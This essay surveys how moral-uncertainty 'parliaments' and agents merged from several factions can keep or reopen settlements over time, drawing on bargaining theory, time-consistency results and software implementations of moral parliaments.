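A parliament that forms anew for each decision handles moral evidence well but can undo the results of bets and trades. Newberry and Ord describe the moral parliament as appearing "mid-session" whenever it is needed for a decision, with seats that match the person's credences. Unless the new session inherits earlier agreements, a faction that lost a bet or traded away its votes gets its full share back. The table shows what each pair of factions would expect if they knew in advance that the agent would return to equal shares before acting.

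| Bargain | If it stands | If shares are reset |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob bet on the cake's colour | 27, 27 | 20, 20 |
| A and B bet on the event | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.7 |
| Utilitarians and egoists trade across universes | 375, 0.62 | 250.25, 0.5 |

Every faction expects to do worse with the reset, although whichever one loses will want it afterwards.

A reset to the original shares would also undo moral learning. If a person's credence in egoism had fallen from 50% to 10%, the egoist delegates would get back 40 seats out of 100 that her present beliefs don't support. An agent can avoid both problems by recording its credences and agreements separately. It would update the seats when credences changed, and transfer votes only when the evidence named in an agreement arrived. It would still need a rule for votes owed to a theory that has lost most of its credence, since transferring all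 of them conflicts with Lloyd's view and cancelling them makes the delegates of every theory less willing to lend votes.

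## When a settlement is reopened

A record of past agreements is of little use unless the agent also has a rule for changing them. Newberry and Ord do not specify such a rule because their theory, like most theories of moral uncertainty, takes each decision and its options as given.

### Three simple repeal rules

Suppose a person's moral parliament of 100 delegates votes 52 to 48 to give away a tenth of her income. If a majority can repeal the policy at any time, a three-point shift in her credences will end it, and a shift back will restore it.

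Proportional chances voting would make even popular policies short-lived. If 90 of 100 delegates support a policy and the other 10 can move to repeal it once a month, each motion has a 10% chance of passing. The policy will then last ten months on average.

If repeal needs every delegate's consent, a policy stays in force as long as one delegate supports it. It could then remain even after the person has lost almost all belief in the theory behind it.

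None of these rules depends on why the delegates want a change. Votes for repeal could reflect a change in the person's beliefs, or come from delegates who have lost a bet or already received what they bargained for.

### When today's decision is tomorrow's default

A vote on repeal is a choice between a proposal and whatever is already in force. Economists model this as a game in which each decision remains the default until the players replace it.

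Kalandrakis (2004), in *A three-player dynamic majoritarian bargaining game*, studied three players who divide a new dollar in every period. One player, chosen at random, proposes a division. If at least two players vote for it, it takes effect. Otherwise, the previous period's division applies again. Kalandrakis found an equilibrium in which, eventually, each period's proposer takes the whole dollar, regardless of the starting division or how much the players care about the future.

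*On The Centrality of Policy Outcomes in Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Games* (Kalandrakis 2001), an earlier version of the work, shows that the players reach this pattern in at most 2.5 periods on average. The table applies the formulas to three factions that divide 90 units in every period and start with 30 each. Their discount factor, the weight they give to the next period relative to the present one, is 0.9. The table shows one possible order of proposers.

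| Period | Faction 1 | Faction 2 | Faction 3 | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting default | 30 | 30 | 30 | |
| Faction 1 proposes | 69 | 21 | 0 | 1 and 2 |
| Faction 2 proposes | 0 | 90 | 0 | 2 and 3 |
| Faction 1 proposes | 90 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 3 |

Faction 2 accepts 21 in the first vote, although it could keep 30 by refusing, because its later gains exactly make up for the 9 units it gives up now. In the next period it can expect 37 on average if it accepts, compared with 30 if it refuses. After accepting, it would take all 90 if it were the next proposer, and if faction 3 were, faction 3 would leave it 21 in return for its vote.

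Faction 3's vote in the second period looks stranger because it helps faction 2 take everything, but faction 3 gets nothing in that period whichever way it votes. If it blocks the proposal, faction 2 keeps its claim to 21 units, and faction 3 will have to respect that claim when its own turn comes. If it votes for the proposal, two factions will have nothing in the next period, and either will support any proposer without getting any units in return. Faction 3 could then take all 90 units if it were randomly picked to propose.

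Each faction still averages 30 units per period in the long run, so factions that care only about their average lose nothing. Factions with diminishing returns would prefer a steady 30, but they may not get it, because Kalandrakis later found a similar equilibrium for five or more players with diminishing returns.

Here control of the agenda passes between the factions at random and all of them look ahead, unlike in the earlier example, where faction 3 controlled the agenda and tricked short-sighted factions out of their shares.

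The result depends on what the factions are deciding. If they disagree about a single quantity, such as how much to save, each may prefer levels closer to its own ideal. David Baron showed in 1996 that, in this case, majority rule settles at the median player's ideal when each decision stays in force until a majority replaces it. Letting a majority repeal a settlement is therefore much safer for a savings rate than for a division of resources.

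Kalandrakis suggests that the danger helps to explain why legislatures often decide budgets with a fixed fallback, such as zero spending, rather than last year's budget. A merged agent could also use a fixed fallback, of 30 units for each faction. A proposer would have to give one other faction 30 to win its vote, so the worst division would be 60, 30 and 0. The faction with nothing would have a fallback of 30 again in the next period.

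### Majority settlements that last

The same voting rule can produce a division that the factions never change. Anesi and Seidmann (2012) studied committees that can amend their agreements indefinitely in *Bargaining in Standing Committees*. Members could propose divisions that waste some of the resources. The main example has three players and majority rule, and with 90 units to divide, it has three lasting divisions.

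| First proposer | Faction 1 | Faction 2 | Faction 3 | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faction 1 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Faction 2 | 15 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Faction 3 | 30 | 15 | 30 | 15 |

The first faction to propose gets its own row of the table, and that division lasts forever. Every row gives two factions 30, and those two vote against any change. They expect that if they adopted a division outside the table, the next proposer would replace it with its own row. Each faction would then have a two-thirds chance of 30 and a one-third chance of 15, an average of 25.

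The threat works only if the factions are patient. Suppose someone offers a faction all 90 units for one period. With discount factor δ, accepting is worth an average of 90(1 − δ) + 25δ per period, compared with 30 for refusing. The faction refuses if δ is at least 12/13, or about 0.92.

The factions would even reject a proposal to share out the wasted units as 35, 35 and 20. All three would be better off if that division lasted, but they don't expect it to. The settlement therefore fails the sequence test, although no majority wants to reopen it.

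Anesi and Seidmann prove that similar equilibria exist for every voting threshold short of unanimity, if the players are patient enough. Any division can last if it gives something to enough players to meet the threshold. Three factions could keep 30 each, for example, if they expected any departure to lead to a random choice among 30/30/30, 27/30/33 and 30/27/33. This milder threat requires more patience, with a discount factor of at least 60/61, or about 0.98.

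Majority repeal can therefore lead to an equal division that lasts, a wasteful division that lasts, or a new winner in every period, depending on what the factions expect each other to do. Founders could try to fix those expectations by writing each faction's voting behaviour into the code, but with that much control, it would be simpler to write in the division itself. The range of possible outcomes matters more when factions are working parts of the agent and form their own expectations.

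These equilibria also depend on how factions vote when they are indifferent. If the current division is 30/30/15, faction 3 would prefer 15/30/30. Faction 2 gets 30 either way, and the settlement stays in place only because faction 2 votes against changes that leave it no better off.

### Giving every faction a veto

Anesi and Seidmann prove that under unanimity, the factions immediately agree on a division that wastes nothing, and never change it. Each faction can veto any proposal, so the others cannot impose a worse default on it. This rules out the threats that sustained the wasteful divisions.

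With a discount factor of 0.9 and nothing yet allocated, the first proposer gets 36 of the 90 units and the other two factions get 27 each. If the factions start with 30, 30 and 15 units, they keep these amounts, and the proposer gets 6 of the remaining 15 while the others get 4.5 each. A committee that could never reopen its first agreement would choose the same division.

But a veto can also block changes the factions planned from the start. Suppose factions A and B each receive 45 units per period, and A has a discount factor of 0.9 while B's is 0.5. They could agree that B takes 10 extra units now, A takes 15 extra next period, and they then return to 45 each. A gains 0.9 × 15 − 10 = 3.5, and B gains 10 − 0.5 × 15 = 2.5.

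After the first period, however, the default is 35 for A and 55 for B. B can veto the next step and keep 55 forever. A foresees this and refuses the deal. Anesi and Seidmann show that this problem is general. If any two members of a unanimous committee have different discount factors, some other sequence of divisions would be better for everyone. The factions could avoid the problem by voting once on the whole sequence and making that plan the default instead of the current division.

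### Weights that start afresh

An agent can reopen a settlement without any vote if it recalculates the best compromise at each step and ignores how much time has passed. Suppose an agent has a patient faction with a discount factor of 0.9 and an impatient one with a factor of 0.5. It gives them equal weights and chooses the option with the higher weighted value.

The group can have 10 units of value now or 13 one step later. The later 13 units are worth 11.7 to the patient faction and 6.5 to the impatient one. The average is 9.1, so the group takes the 10.

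Suppose the group plans the same choice ten steps ahead. Today, the average value is about 1.75 for 10 units at step 10 and about 2.04 for 13 units at step 11, so the group plans to wait. But if it gives the factions equal weights again at step 10, it will value the immediate 10 units at 10 and the later 13 units at 9.1, and it will abandon the plan.

The reversal occurs because the impatient faction hardly cares about anything ten steps away. When the group compares the present with the next step, its combined discount factor is 0.7, halfway between its members' factors. When it compares step 10 with step 11, the combined factor is almost 0.9, because nearly all the value at that distance belongs to the patient faction. In this example, the group prefers to wait whenever the choice is at least two steps away.

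The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015) that the problem extends beyond weighted sums. If the members of a group discount the future at different rates, any method of combining their preferences that never overrides a unanimous preference either makes one member a dictator or makes the group time-inconsistent.

*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011), an earlier version of the paper, gives the main requirement for consistency: the group's ranking of two plans should not change when both move one step further into the future. In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans showed that conditions of this kind force a well-behaved utility function to use a single, constant discount factor. A group whose members have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 can't meet these conditions without ignoring one of them.

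The theorem might also help to explain impulsive behaviour in individuals. If a group's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and its members count equally, a value *t* steps away gets a combined weight of 1/(1 + *t*). Economists call this hyperbolic discounting and often use it to describe people who plan to be patient but give in when the moment comes. Jackson and Yariv concluded in an early abstract of *Collective Time Preferences* that a decision maker with several "personalities" must be time-inconsistent. But time-inconsistency doesn't show that a person has several personalities, since someone with a single unusual discounting rule would make the same choices.

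Jackson and Yariv also ran laboratory experiments in which one subject chose for several others with different discount factors. About three quarters of these planners favoured the present in the way the theory predicts, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. Roughly a third acted as if maximising the simple sum of the others' payoffs. The rest also seemed to care about how equally they distributed the payoffs.

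### Carrying the weights forward

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency combines properties that are worth separating. They distinguish three:

- Time consistency means that a plan that is best today will still be best tomorrow.
- Time invariance means that the group ranks future plans in the same way at every date.
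- Stationarity means that, at any one date, delaying two plans equally does not change their ranking.

Any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. A group that takes account of different discount factors can't be stationary, so it has to give up either time consistency or time invariance. Jackson and Yariv assume that the group keeps time invariance, but a group that gives it up can keep to its plans.

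Millner and Heal show how the weights must change for this to work. At each date, the group multiplies every member's original weight by that member's discount factor raised to the number of steps that have passed. In the example, after ten steps the original weights of 0.5 become 0.5 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.174 and 0.5 × 0.5^10 ≈ 0.0005. The table shows these weights rescaled to add up to 1.

| When the group chooses | Patient weight | Impatient weight | Value of 10 at once | Value of 13 a step later |
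|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 9.1 |
| Step 10, weights reset | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 9.1 |
| Step 10, weights carried forward | 0.997 | 0.003 | 10 | 11.7 |

If the group carries the original weights forward, it waits at step 10, as it planned. The settlement stays the same even though the weights change when viewed from each new date. Millner and Heal show that this is equivalent to keeping the weights constant and always measuring each member's total value from the starting date.

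The impatient faction gets its way in the early decisions, which matter most to it, so ending up with only 0.3% of the weight may be less unfair than it seems. Suppose the group faces a new choice between 10 now and 13 a step later at every step, forever. The next table shows each faction's total gain or loss under two rules, relative to tossing a fair coin for each choice and as judged at the start.

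| Rule | Patient faction | Impatient faction |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to equal weights each time | −8.5 | +3.5 |
| Carry the original weights forward | +5.3 | +1.75 |

Resetting the weights gives every decision to the impatient faction, because the group always compares 10 with 9.1. A patient founder who understood this would refuse to join, even though the weights look equal. If the group carries the weights forward, the impatient faction makes the first two decisions and the patient faction makes the rest, and both do better than they would with the coin.

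After those first two choices, the impatient faction has received everything it wanted and would benefit from a reset. Millner and Heal describe a similar temptation for a planner who divides an inheritance equally between 60-year-old twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha. Suppose each gets 100 units, and ten years later Ada has 10 left and Bertha has 90. If the planner then divided the remainder equally, each would get 50, and Ada would have had 140 units in total and Bertha 60.

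Millner and Heal think that starting afresh is often a mistake for a group whose members stay the same, but that it may describe more realistically how successive generations choose. A merged agent is like the fixed group if its founders' goals stay the same. A moral parliament can be more like successive generations, because a theory that gains credence this year may have had no delegates when the parliament made its earlier bargains.

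If every faction had the same discount factor, the agent could keep fixed weights without breaking its plans. Founders could agree on a common factor, but a faction that discounted the future at a different rate would then have a representative that misjudged its interests.

### Keeping promises without an enforcer

Carrying weights forward works only if the faction that benefited early can't change them later. The AI researcher Richard Ngo raises this problem in *Coalitional agency*, which treats an agent's goals as subagents that understand their situation and pursue their own interests. He asks what would make agreements between these subagents binding without external enforcement.

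Ngo worries that later versions of an agent will know more than the versions that made its promises. If an earlier version was badly mistaken, keeping its promise could have very bad consequences. One common argument for keeping promises is that others can predict who will keep them, and will make better deals with those who do. Ngo thinks this argument fails here because the earlier versions would usually be too unsophisticated to predict what their successors would do.

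Ngo suggests that symmetry might instead give an agent a reason to keep its past self's promises. If it breaks them, it has no reason to expect its future self to keep the promises it makes now. An agent that trusts itself over time can make many valuable arrangements that other agents can't, so many agents might converge on keeping commitments as a natural shared rule. Ngo calls these ideas speculative and vague, and says that finding out whether such a rule exists is a central aim of his research.

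If a later version of the agent claims an exception because it knows better than its predecessor, its own successor will probably know better still and could claim the same exception. This makes the symmetry argument stronger than it first appears, as long as the agent is considering its interests as a whole.

For a single faction, the argument depends on how much it will need other factions' trust. Suppose breaking a promise would bring a faction 10 units at once, while being trusted is worth 2 units in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.9, that trust is worth 18 units now, so the faction keeps its promise. With a discount factor of 0.5, it is worth only 2, so the faction breaks the promise. The impatient faction in the earlier example therefore has the most to gain from a reset and the least reason to worry about its reputation.

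A faction that expects to control every future decision also gains little from trust. Self-trust protects a minority best when power is likely to change hands, because the winning faction may later need that protection itself.

Ngo adds that a more capable agent can often satisfy its past selves with little sacrifice, because it has more resources and can find more ways to benefit everyone. This is true if the promise is for a fixed amount. A debt of 10 units takes a tenth of an income of 100 but only a thousandth of an income of 10,000. If founders instead promise each other fixed shares, the amount owed grows with the agent's wealth. A founder promised 40% of a factory would be owed 40% of a galaxy if the agent came to own one, and the temptation to reopen the terms may then be much greater.

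Promises can also lose their meaning as the agent learns. Ngo imagines a medieval believer whose main goal is to get his soul into heaven. If he later concludes that souls and heaven don't exist, he can drop the goal or replace it with something related, such as avoiding torture while alive. A faction with such a goal might have bargained for a large share of the agent's resources. After the discovery, the other factions could claim that it has nothing left to spend them on, while it insisted on a replacement goal. Even factions that intended to keep their promises would have to bargain over what those promises now required.

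### Handing enforcement to a machine

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman take a different view of enforcement in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human) would make extremely stable institutions possible. These institutions could pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They could also preserve a settlement between factions.

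Human institutions change partly because they rely on people with goals of their own. An institution run by AI systems could avoid this, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe several ways to keep its values fixed:

1. The institution stores its values digitally in many places and uses error correction to repair damaged copies.
2. For routine work, it frequently resets its AI systems to a version that it has already tested.
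3. For important or unfamiliar decisions, it starts a fresh copy of an AI with the original values and tells it only what it needs to know.
4. It asks many copies with slightly different experiences to judge the same question, and follows the majority.

The majority vote can remove random errors very effectively. If each of 11 copies independently has a 10% chance of drifting to the wrong answer, the chance that most of them do is about 0.03%. But the vote offers little protection against an argument that would change every copy's mind in the same way.

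A separate system that controlled the agent's resources and followed only the original terms would answer Ngo's question by supplying the enforcement he assumes is missing. Factions then wouldn't need to trust their successors. The patient faction could concede the early decisions, knowing that the impatient one would not get its old weight back.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely. It requires a reliable way to give AI systems the intended goals, which they say nobody yet has. The system must also withstand attack. Their strongest claim concerns an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up and that has no serious rival. A merged agent with powerful competitors might lose control of its resources, however well it preserved the terms of its settlement.

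Unforeseen cases can also reopen a settlement between factions. An institution with a single set of values can ask a restored copy of its original AI what to do. A merged agent might have to restore a copy of each founder, and the copies could disagree. The factions would then have to bargain over the new case, and they might also argue about what information each copy should receive before giving its opinion. Founders could limit these disputes by agreeing in advance on a tie-breaking rule, such as tossing a coin or dividing the disputed resources according to their original shares.

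Preserving the terms perfectly would also preserve their mistakes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman warn that a stable institution with badly chosen, inflexible values could be an existential risk. Some ways of preventing drift also have serious drawbacks. At the extreme, an institution could ban any reasoning that might change its values and halt progress in philosophy. Founders who cared only about paperclips and staples might accept this, but it would defeat the purpose of a moral parliament, whose seats are supposed to change when the person hears a better argument.

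An institution can fix only some things. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that its values could depend on certain people's decisions and be protected from every other source of change. An agent could likewise make its repeal rule permanent and leave its policies open to change. A moral parliament could permanently require its seats to follow the person's current credences. A merged agent could let a majority revise everyday policies but require every founder's restored copy to approve any change to the shares.

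## Parliaments of values built in software

Since 2020, researchers have built small programs in which several moral theories share control of one agent. To write such a program, designers must specify every step of the procedure, which exposes problems that are easy to miss on paper. The programs provide less evidence about whether a settlement between the theories would last, because they rarely carry anything over from one decision to the next.

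### Theories with voting budgets

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained simulated agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Each moral theory had its own reward function and a fixed credence. To avoid putting the theories on a common scale, they adopted a principle of proportional say. Every theory gets the same voting budget, voting uses up that budget at the same rate for all theories, and the program then multiplies each theory's votes by its credence.

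Multiplying the budgets by credence instead would give a theory more voting power if it were split into identical copies. Suppose a vote of strength *v* uses *v*² of a theory's budget. A theory with 60% of the total budget can cast a vote of strength √0.6, or about 0.77, and a rival with 40% can cast one of about 0.63. If the rival is split into two identical theories with 20% each, their combined vote is 2√0.2, or about 0.89, which is enough to win.

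Ecoffet and Lehman rejected lotteries because of what they call the doomsday button, an action that a theory with 0.1% credence favours and all the others consider disastrous. If the agent drew a ballot at every step, it would have a 63% chance of pressing the button within 1,000 steps. Drawing once before deployment would reduce the danger, but different teams might deploy many agents, and each revision of the credences could require another draw. The objection is weaker if delegates can negotiate first, since those for the other theories would have a strong reason to offer the low-credence theory's delegate concessions. But in this example that theory is indifferent among the remaining actions, so the concessions would have to come in another decision.

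Their first voting rule, Nash voting, is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and has no direct connection with the Nash bargaining solution. At each step, every theory votes for or against each action, and the action with the highest credence-weighted total wins. Voting uses up each theory's budget, which has to last for the whole episode.

Ecoffet and Lehman tested the rule in grid-worlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. A runaway trolley is about to hit X people, and the agent can divert it towards one bystander. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes. When the agent faced this choice only once, saving votes had no benefit, so both theories cast all their votes and the one with more credence always won, however many people were on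 the track.

The result changed when the agent faced two trolley problems in a row with a single vote budget for both, without knowing how many people the second would endanger. The theories then saved votes if the first problem had low stakes, much as voters do with storable votes. However, they could not promise each other votes, so this tested repeated decisions but not trades across time.

Nash voting also failed to find compromises. In another grid-world the agent had three options.

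| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is an obvious compromise when X is large, but the agent almost always either pushed the man or did nothing. Each theory had learned exactly how its opponent voted, so the theory with more credence could counter those votes and get its preferred outcome. When Ecoffet and Lehman hid each opponent's identity during training, the agent sometimes chose the compromise.

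### Voting by typical stakes

Under their second rule, variance voting, the theories no longer choose their votes. Like the averaging rule that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compared with bargaining, it rescales the theories' scores to have the same spread, but it measures the typical spread across all the situations the agent meets. A theory therefore votes more strongly when the stakes are higher than usual by its own standards.

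This rule does select the compromise. If the agent only ever faces the three-option choice and X is 5, the two theories' scores have the same spread, so the rule reduces to a credence-weighted sum. Diverting the trolley then wins whenever the utilitarian theory has between 25% and 75% of the credence.

Its weakness is that adding an option no theory favors can change the result, as adding the rat experiments did under the Nash bargaining rule. Ecoffet and Lehman added an action to the original trolley problem that scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The agent never took it, but it often stopped diverting the trolley. In a single choice with five people on the track, the extra action raises the credence utilitarianism needs to get the trolley diverted from just over 50% to about 89%. This happens because the action widens the range of utilitarianism's scores so much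 that the difference between one death and five becomes small by comparison.

The typical spread also depends on the situations the agent's own behaviour leads it into. The theories' relative weights could therefore shift if the agent moved to a new environment, even if its credence in each theory stayed the same.

One programming error matters for any agent that makes decisions in sequence. In a third grid-world, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the man. Q-learning, a standard learning method, estimated the value of lying for each theory as if that theory would also control the next step. The utilitarian theory therefore voted heavily for the lie, but it lost the vote on pushing. The agent lied and then let the trolley run on, which was worse for deontology than doing nothing and no better for utilitarianism. The sequence test detects this kind of failure. Ecoffet and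 Lehman largely fixed it by making each theory predict what the joint agent would actually do next.

They also proposed training agents under many different credences, so that a designer could change the seat shares later and the agent would respond immediately, without retraining. But the procedure keeps no record of concessions that one theory made to another, so there are no earlier bargains to reopen when the credences change.

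### Language models as delegates

Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023), in *Automated Parliaments*, designed a moral parliament whose delegates are language models. Each delegate represents deontology, utilitarianism or virtue ethics, and consists of three models: a generator that writes answers, a modifier that edits other delegates' answers, and an evaluator that scores them. The delegates answer a moral question in four steps:

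1. Each generator writes an answer that fits its own theory.
2. The answers pass around the parliament until every modifier has edited every answer except its own delegate's.
3. Each evaluator gives every edited answer a score from 0 to 1.
4. The answer with the highest credence-weighted total wins.

A modifier earns reward for satisfying both its own theory and the others. It gets a bonus if its version wins, provided its own evaluator scores that version highly enough. Ouwerx and colleagues feared that without this condition, modifiers would become "people pleasers" that abandoned their theories to collect votes.

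The paper also says that the delegates debate, believing that proportional chances voting will decide the outcome. But the four steps include no such vote. They pick the answer with the highest weighted score, which is a form of maximising expected choiceworthiness. Limiting scores to between 0 and 1 does at least prevent fanaticism, because a theory with 1% credence can change an answer's total by at most 0.01.

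Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the evaluators. They showed Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 moral questions with answers that people had scored three times, once for each theory. The models then scored 20 new answers. For comparison, the models also gave each new answer a single score to stand for all three theories. The table shows the total squared difference from the human scores, so lower is better.

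| Model | One score per theory | Single score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.98 | 4.60 |
| Bard | 3.39 | 12.23 |
| ChatGPT | 3.78 | 10.6 |

The error fell by 57% on average, but the comparison favours the parliament. One of the test answers says that lying is wrong even if it hurts nobody, and its human scores are 1 for deontology, 0.1 for utilitarianism and 0.8 for virtue ethics. Any single score would have a total squared error of at least 0.45 on that answer, no matter how good the model was. The single-score models also had no worked examples. Models with 40 examples could estimate each theory's verdict with a typical error of 0.22 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a fairer summary of the result.

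The delegates in this experiment did not debate, edit or vote, so it gives no evidence on whether language-model delegates would reach compromises or keep to them. Ouwerx and colleagues recognised that decisions taken one at a time could be inconsistent. They suggested giving the delegates larger sets of decisions or a record of past evaluations, but tried neither.

### Planning a whole sequence at once

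*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that chooses a complete plan before it acts. The people responsible for the system rank its moral theories instead of assigning them credences, and may give several theories the same rank.

The program compares plans by a method adapted from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who proposed judging a decision by imagining how one would look back on it from each possible outcome. An outcome counts against a plan if, according to some theory, another plan could have led to a better outcome and had better prospects from the start. A higher-ranked theory that favors the original plan can cancel this objection. For each plan, the program adds up the remaining objections, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Kolker and colleagues call this total the plan's non-acceptability, and the program picks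 the plan with the lowest total.

Their test case concerns Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. His next delivery is 200 minutes away. Hal has a 60% chance of dying in every ten minutes he goes without insulin, and if he took Carla's, she would have a 10% chance of dying in every ten minutes without it. One theory counts only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's.

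| Theories and ranking | Plan | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's, ranked equally | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare ranked first | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare ranked first | Steal | 0 |
| Both ranked equally, with an absolute ban on stealing | Steal | 0.237 |

A complaint count of zero under a strict ranking can hide a serious objection. When Carla's welfare comes first, Hal waits and will almost certainly die, yet the program records no complaint because the ranking gives the theory that values his welfare no way to register one. In a parliament, a faction representing that theory would have good reason to reopen the decision.

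The program plans the whole sequence in advance, which avoids decisions that make sense separately but not together. However, this approach has the same complexity that makes an omnibus session impractical. Hal's problem has only 286 combinations of situation and time, and the program solved it in less than a tenth of a second, but the number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. Kolker and colleagues recommend the method for small problems that deserve close ethical scrutiny. The method doesn't include bargaining between theories, and it has no step for raising a theory's objections to the plan once the agent has begun to carry it out.

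### When every theory prefers the losing option

The weak Pareto principle requires an agent to prefer one option to another if all its theories rank that option higher. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, prove that an agent can violate this principle if it adjusts its credences to the circumstances of each option.

In one thought experiment, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either a store of scarce insulin in the left-hand room or an unconscious patient in the right-hand one. The robot has little time to calculate, so it puts less trust in verdicts that depend on long predictions. Act utilitarianism requires predicting consequences for both rooms. Two-level utilitarianism requires predictions only for the left-hand room, because a simple rule about saving lives covers the right-hand one. The robot starts with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in the two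 theories, multiplies them by 0.1 wherever a verdict depends on predictions, and then rescales them to add up to 1.

| | Credences for left room | Score for left room | Credences for right room | Score for right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories prefer the left room, but the robot goes right. This happens only because the credences differ between the rooms. If the credences were 0.6 and 0.4 in both rooms, the left room would score 2.2 and the right 1.2. If they were 0.13 and 0.87 in both, the left would score about 3.6 and the right about 2.6.

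Szabo and Modgil argue that this isn't a defect and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. In the best-known case, women had higher admission rates than men in individual departments at Berkeley but a lower rate overall, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

One argument for the robot's choice is that both theories prefer the left-hand room because of predictions the robot has reason to distrust, so their agreement may count for little. But if the predictions are the problem, correcting them seems more natural than leaving them alone and reducing the theories' influence. As long as both theories still prefer the left-hand room, the factions representing them share a motive to overturn the decision. Szabo and Modgil's theorem covers single decisions, so it doesn't address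 what would happen if factions could act on that motive.

### Which compromises people prefer

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people to choose between the compromises that different rules select. In their scenarios, a health department has three proposals that would affect three groups of equal size. The numbers in the example below are dollars saved on an average medical visit.

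| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

A utilitarian sum favours proposal two, while a Nash-style product favours proposal three. Moore and colleagues presented participants with scenarios where the two rules disagreed. They recruited 102 participants for each of four conditions, which differed in the charts provided, and collected 216 responses per condition. Random guessing would have matched each rule a third of the time.

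| Charts | Matched the product | Matched the sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17% |
| Bar chart whose area represents the sum | 76% | 12% |
| 3-D chart whose volume represents the product | 67% | 18% |
| Both | 73% | 11% |

The preference for the product was just as strong when the chart made the sum easier to see. People also preferred the product to a rule that considers only the worst-off group and, whenever the two gave different results, to rules that subtract a penalty for inequality from the sum. Confusion may partly explain the weaker result without charts. When both rules selected the same proposal, only 42% of responses without charts matched it, compared with 64% to 76% with charts.

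The choice of rule matters more for some decisions than for others. The sum and the product gave different results in 15% of cases in one large collection of everyday moral dilemmas, but in only 0.7% of cases from a study of self-driving car accidents.

Moore and colleagues studied one-off choices by US adults who had nothing to gain or lose, so the results measure what outsiders consider a good compromise. The groups themselves might not keep to it. Most participants favoured proposal three, but groups 2 and 3 would each get only 51 from it and 101 from proposal two, so they would switch to proposal two if a majority could reopen the decision.

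### Dividing a budget between worldviews

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, wrote *Metanormative Methods* to accompany its Moral Parliament Tool, which lets users divide a charitable budget among projects. Users assign credences to worldviews, each combining views about what is valuable with an attitude to risk. The worldviews' delegates then vote on ways to split the money, such as 90% for tuberculosis treatment and 10% for cash transfers.

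The supplement illustrates the choice of rule with a village that could clear a forest to feed its people, but would destroy the last habitat of a monkey species by doing so. The decision-maker has 40% credence in a worldview that favors preserving the forest and 30% in each of two that favor clearing it. The supplement gives no scores, but the illustrative ones below show how far the rules can diverge.

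| Worldview | Preserve the forest | Clear half | Clear it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species-neutral justice (40%) | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Species-neutral utilitarianism (30%) | 0 | 6.5 | 10 |
| Humans-only prioritarianism (30%) | 0 | 6.5 | 10 |

Following the most probable worldview means preserving the forest. Clearing it wins a simple vote by 60 to 40 and also has the highest expected choiceworthiness, at 6 compared with 5.9 for clearing half. Under maximin, which means choosing the option whose lowest score is highest, half the forest is cleared. Delegates could also agree to clear half if the alternative to a deal were a ballot lottery, since the lottery would give them expected scores of only 4, 6 and 6.

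The results also depend on assumptions about the projects. In the tool, even the rule of following one's favourite theory spreads money over several projects, because they have diminishing returns. For example, if spending *x* on one project is worth 2√*x* under that theory and spending *y* on another is worth √*y*, the best split is 80/20. If users switch off diminishing returns, the rule sends all the money to the favourite theory's top project.

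Rethink Priorities suggests that bargaining describes charities and moral communities, whose members control separate resources, more literally than it describes a single person. For an individual, it thinks we can reasonably assume that the theories' delegates know everything about one another and can't vote strategically. It leaves open whether groups should allow extortion and how they could formally prohibit it. The tool divides a budget among projects, but it doesn't test whether delegates would honour the division later if new projects or evidence gave some of them a reason to change it.

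### Looking for factions in trained networks

In all these systems, the designers created the factions. Ecoffet and Lehman wrote a reward function for each theory, and Ouwerx and colleagues told language models which theories to score. One language model could estimate the verdicts of three theories, which shows that it has learned something about each but not that it holds them as competing values.

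Behaviour that looks like compromise is also weak evidence of factions. Moore and colleagues gave their scenarios to GPT-4, a 2023 model, which favoured the product rule over the sum rule even more strongly than people did. But in their main set of scenarios, when both rules recommended the same proposal, GPT-4 chose it more often than chance in only one of four conditions, so something other than either rule seems to have driven its choices.

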